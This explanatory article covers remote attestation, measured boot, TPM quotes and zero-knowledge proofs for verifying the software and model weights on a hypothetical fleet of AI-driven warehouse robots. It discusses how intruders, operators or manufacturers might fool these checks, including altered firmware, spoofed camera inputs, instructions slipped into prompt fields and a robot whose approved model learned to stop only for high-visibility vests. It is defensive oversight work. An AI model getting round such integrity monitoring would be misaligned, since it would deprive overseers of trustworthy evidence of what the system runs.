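# Zero-knowledge proofs of firmware integrity for deployed AI systems: remote attestation, periodic heartbeats and their limits

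## What it means to prove that a deployed machine runs approved software

In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant party evidence of what software it holds or runs. A bank's server can use this evidence to refuse to deal with a computer in an unknown state, and a network operator can use it to keep compromised devices out. For a deployed robot or AI model, the aim is to show repeatedly that the machine still runs the approved software. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so it may let people check the evidence even if they have no right to see the software.

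A hypothetical operator runs 10,000 robots in warehouses that belong to its customers. Each robot has a control board whose firmware (the software built into a piece of hardware) drives the motors, and a Linux computer that runs a neural network with 7 billion parameters. The network takes in camera images and chooses the robot's next action. The robots' manufacturer also trained the network. Before the first robot was deployed, a safety assessor approved one release of the firmware, the operating system and the model.

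The operator wants to know whether all 10,000 robots still have that release installed or whether someone has altered a few of them. A customer whose staff walk among the robots wants to know the same thing without relying on the operator's word. Months after an injury, a regulator may ask what one robot was running at 14:05 on a given day and whether the approved model chose the movement that caused the injury. The manufacturer wants to answer them all without revealing the firmware or the model's weights (the numbers set during training), because a competitor could copy both.

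### Hashes, signatures, commitments and trees

A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data, even a 14-gigabyte weight file, into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces an entirely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file. The hash of a piece of code, data or configuration on the robot is a *measurement*, and the measurement the approved software should produce is its *reference value*.

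A measurement is only a number that anyone could send, so it needs a digital signature to show where it came from. The holder of a private key signs the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signing key must be kept where altered software cannot reach it. Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, in *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, a review of 110 publications from 2020 to 2025, point out that a compromised operating system can force the monitoring software on it to report a healthy machine. Designers therefore start from a *root of trust*, the small part of the machine that takes or signs measurements and that everyone must trust without measuring it. They usually combine it with measured boot, in which each stage of start-up hashes the next one before handing over control. An *attestation report* consists of measurements signed with a key that the root of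 trust protects.

A report signed while a machine was running approved software still carries a valid signature after the software changes. To prevent its reuse, the checking party sends a *nonce*, a fresh random number, which the machine must sign along with its measurements. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) describes this exchange in three stages: challenge, attest and verify. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be older. A robot that measured its software at startup on Monday can sign those measurements with a nonce it receives on Thursday. Its state may also change a second after it signs. This is one reason to demand a *heartbeat*, a report or proof that the machine must deliver at set or random intervals.

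A *commitment* is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. ZKProof (2022), the reference text of an open initiative among cryptographers and companies, likens it to an envelope and writes it C = Comm(v, r), where v is the hidden value and r a random number. The manufacturer could publish a commitment to the model's weights and could not then swap them unnoticed. The random number keeps others from finding the hidden value by testing guesses. If the manufacturer published a bare hash of the firmware instead, anyone with copies of the twenty released versions could hash each one and see which matched.

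A Merkle tree lets one hash represent a whole list. Suppose the manufacturer has approved eight firmware builds with hashes h1 to h8. It joins neighbouring hashes end to end and hashes each pair, so that h12 = H(h1‖h2) and h34 = H(h3‖h4). It then hashes the four results in pairs to get h1234 and h5678, and hashes those two together to get the root, R. A change to any build changes R. To show that h3 is on the list, a prover needs to supply only h4, h12 and h5678. The checker computes h34 from h3 and h4, then h1234 from h12 and h34, and checks that hashing h1234 with h5678 gives R. A list of 1,024 builds requires ten supplied hashes, and doubling the list adds one.

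### Who reports, who checks and who decides

The usual names for the parties come from *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an architecture that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023. The *attester* is the machine that reports, here the robot. The *verifier* checks the report against the reference values and issues a result. The *relying party* acts on the result, for instance by opening the warehouse gate or keeping it closed. The verifier also needs someone to supply the reference values and an endorser to vouch that the robot's signing key is stored in protected hardware. The manufacturer often fills both roles.

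One party can hold several roles. When the operator monitors its own fleet, it is both verifier and relying party. A customer can receive a verifier's result in two ways. The robot can fetch a signed result from the verifier and present it at each gate, which Birkholz and colleagues compare to a passport, or the gate can forward the robot's report to the verifier, much as an employer orders a background check. Either arrangement works as long as the customer, not the operator, chooses the verifier.

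The robot is an attester with more than one computer, which Birkholz and colleagues treat as a composite device. In their example of a large network router, each slot produces evidence about itself, and a main slot collects all of it and passes it on. In the robot, the Linux computer would collect the motor board's evidence and pass it on. If the board cannot sign its own measurements, the customer has only the Linux computer's report on the board, which moves the wheels. Attestation can also be used between parts of the robot. Birkholz and colleagues describe dangerous physical equipment that accepts commands only from devices that have passed attestation, and the motor board could require the same of the Linux computer.

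### What a zero-knowledge proof is

An ordinary attestation report reveals which software a machine runs, or at least its version. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker can use this information to target machines with vulnerable firmware. Manufacturers that keep their builds secret also have a commercial reason to object. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff formalized in 1985 according to IEEE's *Zero Knowledge Proof*, offer a way to avoid this disclosure.

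In the tree of eight builds, the root R is public, and the *prover*, the party that makes the proof, holds one of the builds, w, which is secret. The prover has to prove that it knows a value w and a route through the tree from H(w) to R. It puts w and the route into a proof algorithm, which produces a string of data. The verifier runs a checking algorithm on that string and R, and gets "accept" or "reject". The proof system must have three properties.

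- **Completeness.** A prover who does hold an approved build and its route, and follows the procedure, gets "accept".
- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, no prover can get "accept", whatever data it sends, except with a negligible chance.
- **Zero-knowledge.** The verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing more. It does not learn w, or even which of the eight builds w is.

Soundness alone is not enough in this example if the hash function can produce every 256-bit string. Some value then hashes to any given entry, so proving that such a value exists gives the verifier no information. The verifier needs a *proof of knowledge*, which ZKProof describes as a proof for which one could, in an idealized setting, extract the secret from the prover.

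The third property has an exact definition. An adversary receives, with equal probability, either a real proof or an imitation that a simulator made without w, and must guess which it received. The adversary's advantage is |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|. If no efficient adversary can gain a significant advantage, the real proof cannot have disclosed anything useful about w, because efficient adversaries cannot reliably tell it from a string made without w. The simulator can make such an imitation only because a simulated setup gives it a trapdoor, which a real prover lacks. Some proof systems need a trusted party, or several parties jointly, to run their setup, which adds to the list of people to trust.

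Anyone can check a proof that is a single message with a public setup, so an operator, a customer and a regulator could all check the same proof from a robot. A zkSNARK is a short proof of this single-message, or non-interactive, kind. *PIRANHAS* (Hofmann, Lehwalder and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slow spread of remote attestation partly to the lack of such public checking and partly to the need for live exchanges. The zRA protocol of 2024 was designed to remove both obstacles. Standards are still at an early stage. ISO/IEC (2026) has issued guidelines on zero-knowledge proofs for privacy, while NIST, the US standards institute, is still inviting candidate schemes.

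The proof in the example also shows only that whoever answered knows an approved build. A robot could keep that build in a file, prove knowledge of it every hour, and run something else. A zero-knowledge proof can hide a measurement from the verifier, but some part of the robot still has to measure the software that actually controls it. Wegscheider and colleagues describe a scheme, ZKSA, in which a device proves that its software state is consistent with a Merkle root without disclosing the software. The value of such a proof depends on how the device determined its software state.

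### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The robot runs approved software" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

*Code integrity* means that the software and weights on the robot are the approved ones, unaltered. It fails when an intruder replaces the motor firmware with a build without the speed limit. Hashes of stored files help verify code integrity but little else. Wegscheider and colleagues class these hashes as static evidence, as opposed to dynamic evidence such as the contents of memory or the path a program takes as it runs.

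*Computation integrity* means that a given output came from running the approved software on a given input. Suppose someone clips a laptop onto the cable between the Linux computer and the motor board and sends the command "advance" as if it came from the model, when the model, given the same camera image, would have chosen "stop". Every file on both computers still matches its reference value, so code integrity holds, but the command did not come from the model. A faulty memory chip that garbles the model's arithmetic would also violate computation integrity, even without an attacker. The regulator's question about 14:05 concerns computation integrity, and the matching evidence is *provable inference*, a proof that a given output follows from committed weights and a given input. Such a proof covers one output and does not establish what other software is on the robot or whether the input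 was genuine. If the intruder feeds the model yesterday's picture of an empty aisle, the computation is still correct.

*Goal integrity* means that the system pursues what its approvers intended in the situations it meets. The approvers of the fleet wanted robots that stop for people. If everyone in the training images and acceptance tests wore a high-visibility vest, the model might learn to stop for vests instead, and a robot might drive on when a visitor in a dark coat steps into the aisle. The robot would still be running the approved weights and computing their output for that image correctly. Approved software can misbehave for other reasons too, and a hash can't detect any of these failures.

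Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, makes a similar distinction for grant evaluation. He proposes running a language model that scores applications inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can report what code it has loaded. The TEE signs a record linking the original application, the text the model received, the model and scoring rules, and the score. An auditor can then detect a swapped model or a score that someone changed afterwards. The record does not show whether the score was fair, and Bicakci says plainly that a poorly trained model, consistently applied, produces poor evaluations that pass attestation. The same limit applies to the robot fleet, but a grant panel can overrule a bad score before it does harm, while nobody reviews the commands a robot's model sends to its motors.

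### Who might lie

Evidence that satisfies the operator may be worthless to the customer, because they distrust different people.

An intruder who breaks into the Linux computer over the network, without physical access to the robot, would obviously try to leave the monitoring software in place and make it report that all is well. Against this intruder, the operator needs a root of trust that the Linux system cannot alter, and may need nothing more elaborate.

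A thief who steals a robot has the time and tools to attack its hardware. The thief may want the model weights, or the signing key, which would let a counterfeit machine pass for a member of the fleet. Only specialized hardware resists the physical attacks that Birkholz and colleagues list, which include opening up the chip, disturbing its power supply or clock, and reading secrets from its power draw.

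The operator has everything the thief has, plus the administrator's password and a legitimate reason to open the case. It may also have a motive to deceive the customer. If a safety update makes the robots slower, an operator paid per delivery could leave the update off and claim to have installed it. Birkholz and colleagues note that a person may reasonably trust a device on their own premises but not the same device in someone else's hands. The customer therefore needs robots whose keys even their owner cannot extract, and a list of reference values that the operator cannot edit. Bicakci finds a conflict of interest wherever the audited body maintains the list of approved configurations, and would give the list to an independent custodian.

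The manufacturer is the hardest party to guard against. It typically installs the signing keys, vouches for the hardware and supplies the reference values, and the verifier is configured to trust it. A dishonest manufacturer, or an intruder in its factory, could sign reports for robots that do not exist or add a bad build to the approved list, and every check would pass. Provable inference removes part of this dependence because it relies on mathematics instead of the chip maker's keys that a TEE requires, though Bicakci judges it computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters. It would not help a regulator who suspects that the approved firmware itself contains a hidden function. In that case, someone other than the manufacturer has to examine the firmware before approving it.

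## Deciding what to measure, from the boot code to the model weights

Someone has to list the files and settings an approval covers before any robot can report on them. If the list is too short, an intruder can change the robot's behaviour through the files and settings left out. If the list includes things that change every day, healthy robots fail the check and the operator learns to ignore the alarms.

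### From power-on to the running model

When the robot's Linux computer powers on, its processor first runs the boot ROM, a small program the chip maker fixed in the silicon. The boot ROM loads the bootloader, which loads the kernel (the core of the operating system). The kernel starts the applications, including the inference program, which loads the model's weights. Measured boot turns this sequence into a measurement chain from the bootloader to the weights. Nothing hashes the boot ROM, so it belongs to the root of trust.

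The hashes need a place where later software cannot rewrite them. Many computers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only *extend* a register, and the chip then computes

new register = H(old register ‖ H(component))

The register starts at zero after each restart.

A toy hash function makes the rule easy to follow by hand. Suppose each component's hash is a number below 97, and the register's new value is the remainder when 5 × (old value) + (component's hash) is divided by 97. The bootloader's hash is 12, the kernel's is 40 and the application's is 71.

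| What the robot loads, in order | After one | After two | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader (12), kernel (40), application (71) | 12 | 3 | 86 |
| Bootloader (12), application (71), kernel (40) | 12 | 34 | 16 |
| Altered bootloader (55), kernel (40), application (71) | 55 | 24 | 94 |

The same three components in a different order give 16 instead of 86, because each step mixes the new hash with everything that came before. Order can matter for safety too, such as when a program that monitors the robot's speed has to start before the program that drives the robot. In the last row, someone has changed one bit of the bootloader. This gives the bootloader an unrelated hash, and the difference carries through to the final value.

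The altered bootloader cannot prevent its own measurement, because the boot ROM hashed it before it ran. It could try to repair the register afterwards. This is easy in the toy version, where a last component with the hash 63 would bring the register from 24 back to 86. With a real 256-bit hash, nobody knows a practical way to find such a component. However, the altered bootloader could record the approved kernel's hash and load a different kernel, so a verifier should distrust every entry that follows a mismatch.

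The final value shows that something changed, but not what, so the robot also keeps a log of the individual hashes. The verifier recomputes the register's value from this log. The log can be stored in ordinary memory because a falsified log would not reproduce the value in the TPM.

### Refusing to start, or recording what started

*Secure boot* blocks unapproved software from running. As Asokan, Nyman and colleagues (2018) explain in *ASSURED*, a design for updating small connected devices, each stage checks a signature on the next stage before launching it. *Measured boot*, which they call authenticated boot, lets any software run and only records its hash. The robot can report the hashes to a verifier and also use them locally to decide whether to unlock a key.

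Secure boot alone would leave the customer with little to check, because a robot that starts has passed some signature check, but the signature might belong to last year's release. Asokan and colleagues add that secure boot handles local configuration poorly, because the manufacturer signs the software before deployment and cannot sign settings that a site administrator chooses later. If each warehouse has its own map and speed limit, measured boot is the practical way to cover those settings.

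The fleet could reasonably use both. The motor board should refuse unapproved firmware, since bad firmware could move the wheels before anyone reads a report. The Linux computer should also record what it loads, so a verifier can see which approved release it has.

Many small controllers already check their firmware at start-up with a cyclic redundancy check, a short checksum that catches memory faults. Asokan and colleagues warn that an attacker can defeat this check by crafting firmware with the same checksum or overwriting the stored one. Newer controllers compare a cryptographic hash of the firmware with a value stored in fuses that the manufacturer can program only once.

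### Small controllers and large file systems

Skartsilas (2025) writes in *Asymmetric Attestation Protocol for Constrained IoT Devices*, a master's thesis from Delft, that a TPM costs too much for low-end devices. He credits England and colleagues with showing that a much smaller feature, a secret that only the boot ROM can read, is enough for attestation at boot. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, built the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) on this idea.

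In DICE, the boot ROM combines the device's secret with the hash of the first layer of firmware. It passes the result to that layer and locks the original secret until the next restart. Each layer can do the same for the layer above it:

secret₁ = H(device secret ‖ H(layer 1))

secret₂ = H(secret₁ ‖ H(layer 2))

Each layer derives its keys from the secret it receives. An altered layer 1 receives a different secret and cannot produce the key that the verifier associates with the approved build. An approved update has the same effect, so designers keep layer 1 small, seldom change it, and let it issue a certificate that contains the hash of the firmware above it. Skartsilas built a prototype on an STM32, a common type of microcontroller, and had it attest to a server, which suggests the robot's motor board could do the same. His industrial partner's confidentiality rules kept him from publishing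 the full source code.

On the Linux computer, programs open thousands of files after the kernel starts. The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash files as programs run or open them, log each hash and extend a TPM register with it. Because many programs start at once, the order of the log entries varies from one boot to the next, and so does the final register value. The verifier therefore has no single reference value for the register. It has to check each logged hash against an approved list and use the register to confirm that the log is complete.

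Another kernel feature, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only partition. It arranges the hashes of the partition's blocks in a Merkle tree, checks each block when a program reads it, and returns an error if it does not match. Thousands of files then share one stable reference value, the root of the tree. But nobody can edit the partition in place, so logs and site settings have to go elsewhere. For the robot, it makes sense to put programs and weights on such a partition and use IMA for the site settings.

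### Fourteen gigabytes of weights

At two bytes each, 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB. At an assumed speed of 2 GB per second, the robot would take 7 seconds to hash the whole file. That delay is acceptable for a robot that restarts once per shift, but it may be too long for one that has just crashed in a busy aisle.

Checking each block as it is read spreads the same hashing work over the loading time. With blocks of 4,096 bytes, the file has about 3.4 million blocks. Their 32-byte hashes take up 109 MB and the upper levels of the tree add about 1 MB, so the tree is less than 1% of the size of the weights. The robot still hashes all 14 GB, because the model needs every block before it can choose its first action. But if the storage supplies only 1 GB per second, loading takes 14 seconds anyway, and a processor that hashes at 2 GB per second can keep up.

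The robot can also compute a single hash while the data arrives, so speed alone doesn't decide between the two methods. Which copy the robot checks matters more. Suppose the inference program hashes the file and then reads it again to load the model. An attacker who controls the storage could supply the approved weights on the first read and altered weights on the second, so the program has to hash the copy it will use. Block-by-block checking avoids this problem because it covers every read, and it stops at the first bad block instead of reporting a result only at the end. Neither method detects changes to the weights once they are in working memory, so repeated checks have to cover those.

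The reference value must also include the method the robot used to compute it, because a hash of the whole file differs from the root of a hash tree even when every byte of the weights is the same. Manufacturers often convert a model to suit a particular chip, which also changes the hash. If the conversion tool writes slightly different bytes on each run, the manufacturer should convert the model once and ship the result, so that all 10,000 robots hold the same file.

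### Giving the weights only to a measured machine

Measurements can also determine which machines may read the weights. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, sketches such an arrangement for data centres. The weights are stored encrypted. A TPM measures each stage of a server's start-up, and a separate key server releases the decryption key only if the measurements show that the machine is isolated as expected, runs reviewed and signed code, and has debugging features switched off. An unapproved machine can still start, but it cannot decrypt the weights.

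In the sketch, only a small part of the system needs to be trusted. A program called the loader runs in its own virtual machine, where it decrypts the weights and sends them to the AI accelerator. The rest of the inference server may change often and handles only encrypted data. It can send requests to the loader, but the loader's virtual accelerator accepts only programs signed by a build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code.

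Anthropic describes this as early research, not a product. For now, Anthropic would rely on its computing providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines, because memory encryption that extends to accelerators is not yet well established. A warehouse offers no comparable physical protection. The design also has a narrower aim than the robot fleet's. Changes outside the loader cannot expose the weights, but requests from there still influence what the model does.

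A robot that used this scheme would therefore need to measure more than a loader, and it would need a connection to the key server whenever it started. The manufacturer could remove the need for a connection by storing the key on the robot and having the TPM unlock it only when the registers hold approved values, but a thief who stole the robot would then have both the encrypted weights and the locked key.

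### What else decides the robot's behaviour

An intruder might be able to make the robot drive faster past people by changing a line in the model's instructions or a value in a settings file, without touching the firmware or the weights.

| Component | What a change could do | Stable reference value? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Alter any action | Yes, one for each release and file format |
| Adapters (small weight files that specialize a model) | Alter behaviour in particular tasks | Yes, if approved together with the base model |
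| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | Change what the model gives priority to | Yes for fixed text; no for inserted dates or task details |
| Sampling settings | Make the choice of action more random | Yes |
| Tool permissions | Let the model open doors or contact other systems | Yes for each site, unless a server grants them during work |
| Safety limits | Raise the top speed or shorten the stopping distance | Yes, for each robot type and site |
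| Sensor firmware | Change the images the model receives | Yes, but only useful if the sensor can report it |
| Motor-controller firmware | Ignore or alter the model's commands | Yes |
| Sensor calibration | Shift where obstacles appear to be | Only for each individual robot |
| Changes learned on the robot | Alter any action, a little more each day | No |
| Stored memory | Mislead the model about the building | No |

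Two files with the same settings in a different order have different hashes, so the manufacturer should use one fixed order and format before hashing them. It should also split the system prompt into a fixed template, which gets a reference value, and a short list of fields that the robot may fill in. If a field such as "site name" accepts any text, someone could put instructions there, so the program that fills the template should limit the length and content of each field. The approval should cover that program too.

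If a server sends the prompt or the permissions at the start of each task, a measurement taken at start-up will miss them. Before using them, the inference program then has to hash them and add the hash to the log.

Sensors are the weakest entries in the table. A camera may contain a processor with its own firmware but no signing key. The Linux computer can request the firmware's version number, but altered firmware can return the approved number. The operator can buy cameras that support attestation or state in the approval that the check excludes camera firmware. Leaving the camera out without saying so would mislead the customer about what an "approved" result covers.

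### Learning on the robot and stored memory

Suppose each robot adjusts its adapter overnight, using what it recorded during the day. By morning the fleet has 10,000 different adapters, and the assessor has seen none of them. A hash can still show whether an adapter has changed since the last report, but the assessor has no approved hash to compare it with.

One solution is to stop training on the robots themselves. The robots collect data, the manufacturer trains one new adapter, the assessor tests it, and the whole fleet receives the same file. This keeps a single reference value for the fleet, but each robot adapts more slowly to its building.

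Another option is to measure the learning process. The training program and its settings can have reference values, and the robot can add the hash of every change to a register, just as it does during start-up. If it also keeps the training data, an auditor could repeat one night's training and check whether it produces the same adapter. The repeat has to be exact, but training on graphics processors often gives slightly different numbers each time. Even an exact match would show only where the adapter came from, not whether it is safe.

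The manufacturer can also let the adapter change but prevent it from altering the safety limits. If the motor board enforces the top speed and stopping distance, and its firmware and settings have reference values, a badly trained adapter can't exceed those limits. Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation similarly prohibits the machine or its operators from modifying the limits of its safety functions where this could create a hazard, and expressly includes the machine's learning phase.

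For robots that work around people, central training plus fixed limits looks like the better default, because an assessor then sees the weights before a robot uses them. Learning on the robot may be worthwhile for harmless tasks such as predicting which shelf will be busy.

Memory raises the same difficulty less obviously. A robot may save notes about its work, such as "aisle 7 is always empty", and feed them to the model the next day. If that note is false, the model can drive too fast in aisle 7 even though the weights and system prompt match their reference values. The simplest remedy is to erase the notes at every restart, since an empty file always has the same hash. If the robot needs the notes, an approved program should write each one in a fixed format and record its time and source. An investigator can then trace a bad note, although nobody will have approved it in advance.

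### Where reference values come from

The manufacturer usually calculates the reference value from the finished release. The operator should not hash the software on a robot in the warehouse to get this value, since that would approve whatever is already there. A customer that distrusts the manufacturer may want to know whether the release matches the source code that the assessor examined.

*Reproducible builds* let the assessor check that firmware and programs match their source code. The manufacturer sets up its tools so that the same source code always produces the same bytes. The assessor can then compile the code independently and compare the hashes, so it doesn't have to trust the manufacturer's build server. This is rarely possible for model weights, because repeating the training would be expensive and would probably give different numbers. The assessor therefore has to test the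 weight file itself and record its hash.

The release then has to reach the robots. The Update Framework (TUF), which Asokan and colleagues describe, divides signing between several roles with separate keys. It can require several signatures for one role, so one stolen key is not enough, and the signed information has an expiry date. Uptane adapts TUF to cars. One computer in the car collects a signed statement from each control unit about its software, and a server replies with what each unit should install. The control units check their updates again, in case an attacker has taken over the computer that distributes them. The robot's motor board should likewise check the manufacturer's signature itself and not rely on the Linux computer.

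Asokan and colleagues object that neither TUF nor Uptane confirms that a device has installed an update correctly. In their design, the manufacturer sets conditions on an update, a local controller authorizes it, and the device sends the controller proof of installation. They tested the design on two commercial boards but left physical attacks out of scope, so the results offer little evidence about an operator who opens the robot's case.

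An old release keeps its valid signature even after someone finds a serious flaw in it, so an intruder could reinstall that release and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection uses a counter that can only go up. The counter stores the lowest version the robot will accept, and the robot refuses anything older. This can conflict with recovery, because a robot whose update fails needs to return to the previous version. The usual compromise is to raise the counter only after the new release has started and passed its own tests. The verifier must also remove the old release's reference values from its list. Otherwise, a robot without a working counter could run the flawed release and still pass attestation.

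During a fleet update, some robots will run the old release and some the new one. If the motor firmware, the operating system and the model each have two approved versions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, and the assessor may have tested only two. The approved list should therefore contain whole combinations rather than separate components.

Several parties have a legitimate say in a new version. The manufacturer can confirm that the build is genuine, the assessor that it passed the tests, and the operator that this is a good time to install it. Requiring signatures from both the manufacturer and the assessor stops either from adding a version to the list of approved versions alone. An independent custodian could hold the list, as Bicakci proposes for grant evaluation. Urgent security fixes need a faster route. A temporary approval that expires after, say, 14 days would let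 the operator install a fix while the assessor completes the tests.

### The Unitree G1

A study of one commercial robot gives some idea of how far products are from this. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) of Alias Robotics opened a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, copied its file system and observed its programs and network traffic. He rates its security architecture as probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far, but lists the lack of runtime attestation for its services among its main weaknesses.

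His findings on boot concern the G1's main chip, the Rockchip RK3588. He reports that public documentation of its secure boot is limited and that reverse engineering of one boot component revealed gaps in the chain of trust. This is a reason to worry about the G1, but trying to start the robot with altered firmware would give stronger evidence. The evidence is more direct for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot from the same manufacturer. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) reports that someone with a USB connection can read and rewrite the storage of its main computer without a password, and that secure boot does not prevent this. A legitimate owner therefore cannot verify what software the robot has.

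The G1's configuration files, which determine the services that the robot starts, have two layers of encryption. Mayoral-Vilches recovered the outer layer's key, which is the same on every G1. The inner layer depends on each robot's hardware identifiers, and he could not decrypt it, so he overstates the result when he writes in his abstract that the static keys enable offline decryption of the configuration. More important for an operator, encryption only hides the settings and does not give a remote verifier a value to compare with an approved one.

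The evidence that the G1 accepts unverified update packages is thin, since the claim appears in one line of an assessment by an AI agent. An operator considering the robot would do better to ask the manufacturer how it checks updates, then test the answer with a package that has an invalid signature.

### Legal duties on software versions

UN Regulation 156, on software updates in vehicles, is a useful model for warehouse robots because it ties software versions to approvals. It does not apply to them, since its scope, as given in the Gulf states' edition (GSO, 2024), is limited to certain categories of road and farm vehicles that permit software updates. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes the RxSWIN, an identification number that the vehicle manufacturer defines for software under a particular regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations adopted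 new provisions on these numbers in November 2025. In April 2026 its task force was still discussing how to apply them to other regulations. An RxSWIN labels software without measuring it, so altered software could still display the same number. A robot maker that borrowed the idea should therefore link each number to a set of hashes.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is broader, covering hardware and software that connects directly or indirectly to another device or network (McCann FitzGerald, *Cyber Resilience Act*), which would include the robots. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and these include providing security updates, according to BSI, the British standards body. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting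 obligations* adds that products sold before December 2027 generally fall under the Act only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although the reporting duty applies to them regardless. A fleet delivered today could therefore remain outside the update rules for its whole life, so a customer who wants updates should put them in the contract.

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, comes closest to requiring what the fleet's customers want. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. The text on EUR-Lex requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make that information easily accessible at all times. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or change to its configuration, whether legitimate or not. A log must record the versions of safety software uploaded after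 the machine goes on the market and cover five years from each upload. A national authority can request the log to check conformity.

That log could help a regulator find out which version a robot had at 14:05. But Annex III does not specify hashes or signatures, so a manufacturer could argue that a version number on a screen is enough. A customer who distrusts the operator should ask for signed measurements regardless.

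The requirements for AI in machinery are also about to change. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026) amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that machinery is now exempt from the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems, so in principle a manufacturer needs no separate assessment under that Act. The European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into Annex III, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. A manufacturer designing its version records now should leave room for the model, its adapters and its settings as well as the conventional safety software.

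## Getting a signed report from the machine and judging whether to believe it

Suppose a robot reaches a customer's gate, which opens only if the customer's verifier approves the robot's software. The robot hashed that software at start-up, and its TPM holds the hashes. The verifier needs a signed copy of the hashes and a reason to trust it.

### From the nonce to the decision

The verifier picks a random nonce n, records when it did so and for which robot, and sends it over the network. A small program on the robot's Linux computer passes n to the TPM, which signs it together with a hash of its registers:

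quote = Sign(attestation key, n ‖ H(registers))

The program returns this signed *quote*, the log of individual measurements and the certificates for the key. Nobody has to trust the program. It can delay or lose the quote, but it cannot forge one because it cannot read the key.

The verifier trusts the key that signs the report because certificates link it to the TPM's maker. *SEDAT* (Dave, Wiseman and Safford, 2021), a design for attesting computers that have a TPM, describes how the maker fuses an endorsement key into the chip and issues a certificate for it. The TPM signs quotes with a separate attestation key, which another certificate ties to the endorsement key. The verifier follows the chain up to the maker's root certificate, which it must have obtained beforehand through a channel it trusts.

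| The verifier checks | It rejects | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | A report whose nonce is missing, used or older than, say, 30 seconds | The number matches no open challenge |
| Signature | A quote that does not verify with the public key | The check fails outright, whether noise or an attacker changed the data |
| Certificate chain | A key with an expired certificate or no unbroken chain to a known manufacturer | The chain ends at an unknown issuer, as it would for a key that someone made in software |
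| Revocation | A certificate that the manufacturer has withdrawn | The rest of the report looks perfect |
| Log | A log that does not reproduce the signed registers | The recomputed value differs from the signed one |
| Reference values | A hash, or a combination of hashes, missing from the approved list | The verifier can see which component differs |

In the toy example with hashes below 97, a robot with the altered bootloader might send a log listing the approved hashes 12, 40 and 71. Those hashes give 86, but the TPM signs 94.

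The verifier has to run all these checks itself. Dave and colleagues found that many existing tools validate the quote on the machine being examined, where altered software could falsely report success. Other tools trust the attestation key without checking the certificates above it, so they cannot detect counterfeit hardware.

A verifier for 10,000 robots also attracts junk traffic. In Dave and colleagues' design, a machine must first send a one-time password derived from a shared secret, so the verifier can discard messages without a valid password using little computation. An attacker can still saturate the network connection, so their claim that the design is completely secure against denial of service goes too far.

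The manufacturer publishes a list of revoked keys, which the verifier cannot always fetch. Rejecting every robot whenever the manufacturer's server is down would stop the warehouse, but a verifier that uses an old list may accept a key that the manufacturer withdrew yesterday. The customer has to set a maximum age for the list, perhaps 24 hours, and accept that a withdrawn key can still work for that long.

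The verifier should report to the gate which check failed, because the right response depends on the failure. A single bad signature may be noise, so the verifier can try again with a new nonce. A hash from last month's release usually means a missed update, which the robot can install at its charging dock. An unknown bootloader hash is a reason to take the robot out of service and examine it. A missing report is also a failure, but how long to wait for one depends on how often the robot must report.

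Operators can use existing standards for the message formats. Wegscheider and colleagues list two recent ones from the Internet Engineering Task Force: RFC 9711, which defines a format for attestation claims, and RFC 9684, which covers challenge-and-response attestation with TPMs.

### What stands behind the signature

The robot's computers differ too much to share one root of trust. An old motor board may have no protected memory, while a server that runs the model may have encrypted memory and a GPU with its own signing key.

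**Timing-based software checks** need no special hardware. SWATT and Pioneer, two designs from the mid-2000s, have the device compute a checksum over its memory in an order that depends on the nonce. Altered firmware can produce the correct checksum by diverting each read to a saved clean copy, but this takes longer. Suppose the checksum makes 10 million reads at 10 clock cycles each on a 100 MHz processor. An unaltered board takes 1 second. If the diversion adds one cycle per read, the altered board takes 1.1 seconds.

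A verifier can easily detect a delay of a tenth of a second over a cable but can easily miss it over a busy wireless network. An attacker can also send the challenge to a faster computer. The verifier therefore has to assume that the board's hardware is exactly as specified, that nobody can write a faster checksum and that the board gets no outside help. A correct answer also doesn't identify the board, because the check uses no secret key.

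This method suits an old motor board if the Linux computer first passes its own attestation, then times the board's response over the robot's internal cable. Wegscheider and colleagues conclude that software-based attestation remains relevant for legacy devices and the smallest microcontrollers. They also describe RealSWATT, which runs the check continuously on a spare processor core to avoid interrupting time-critical work. A motor board with a second core could do the same.

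**Hybrid designs** add a little hardware protection to an ordinary microcontroller. SMART (2012) stores the measuring code in read-only memory, and the processor allows access to the signing key only while that code runs. VRASED, a later design, has a formal proof of its main properties.

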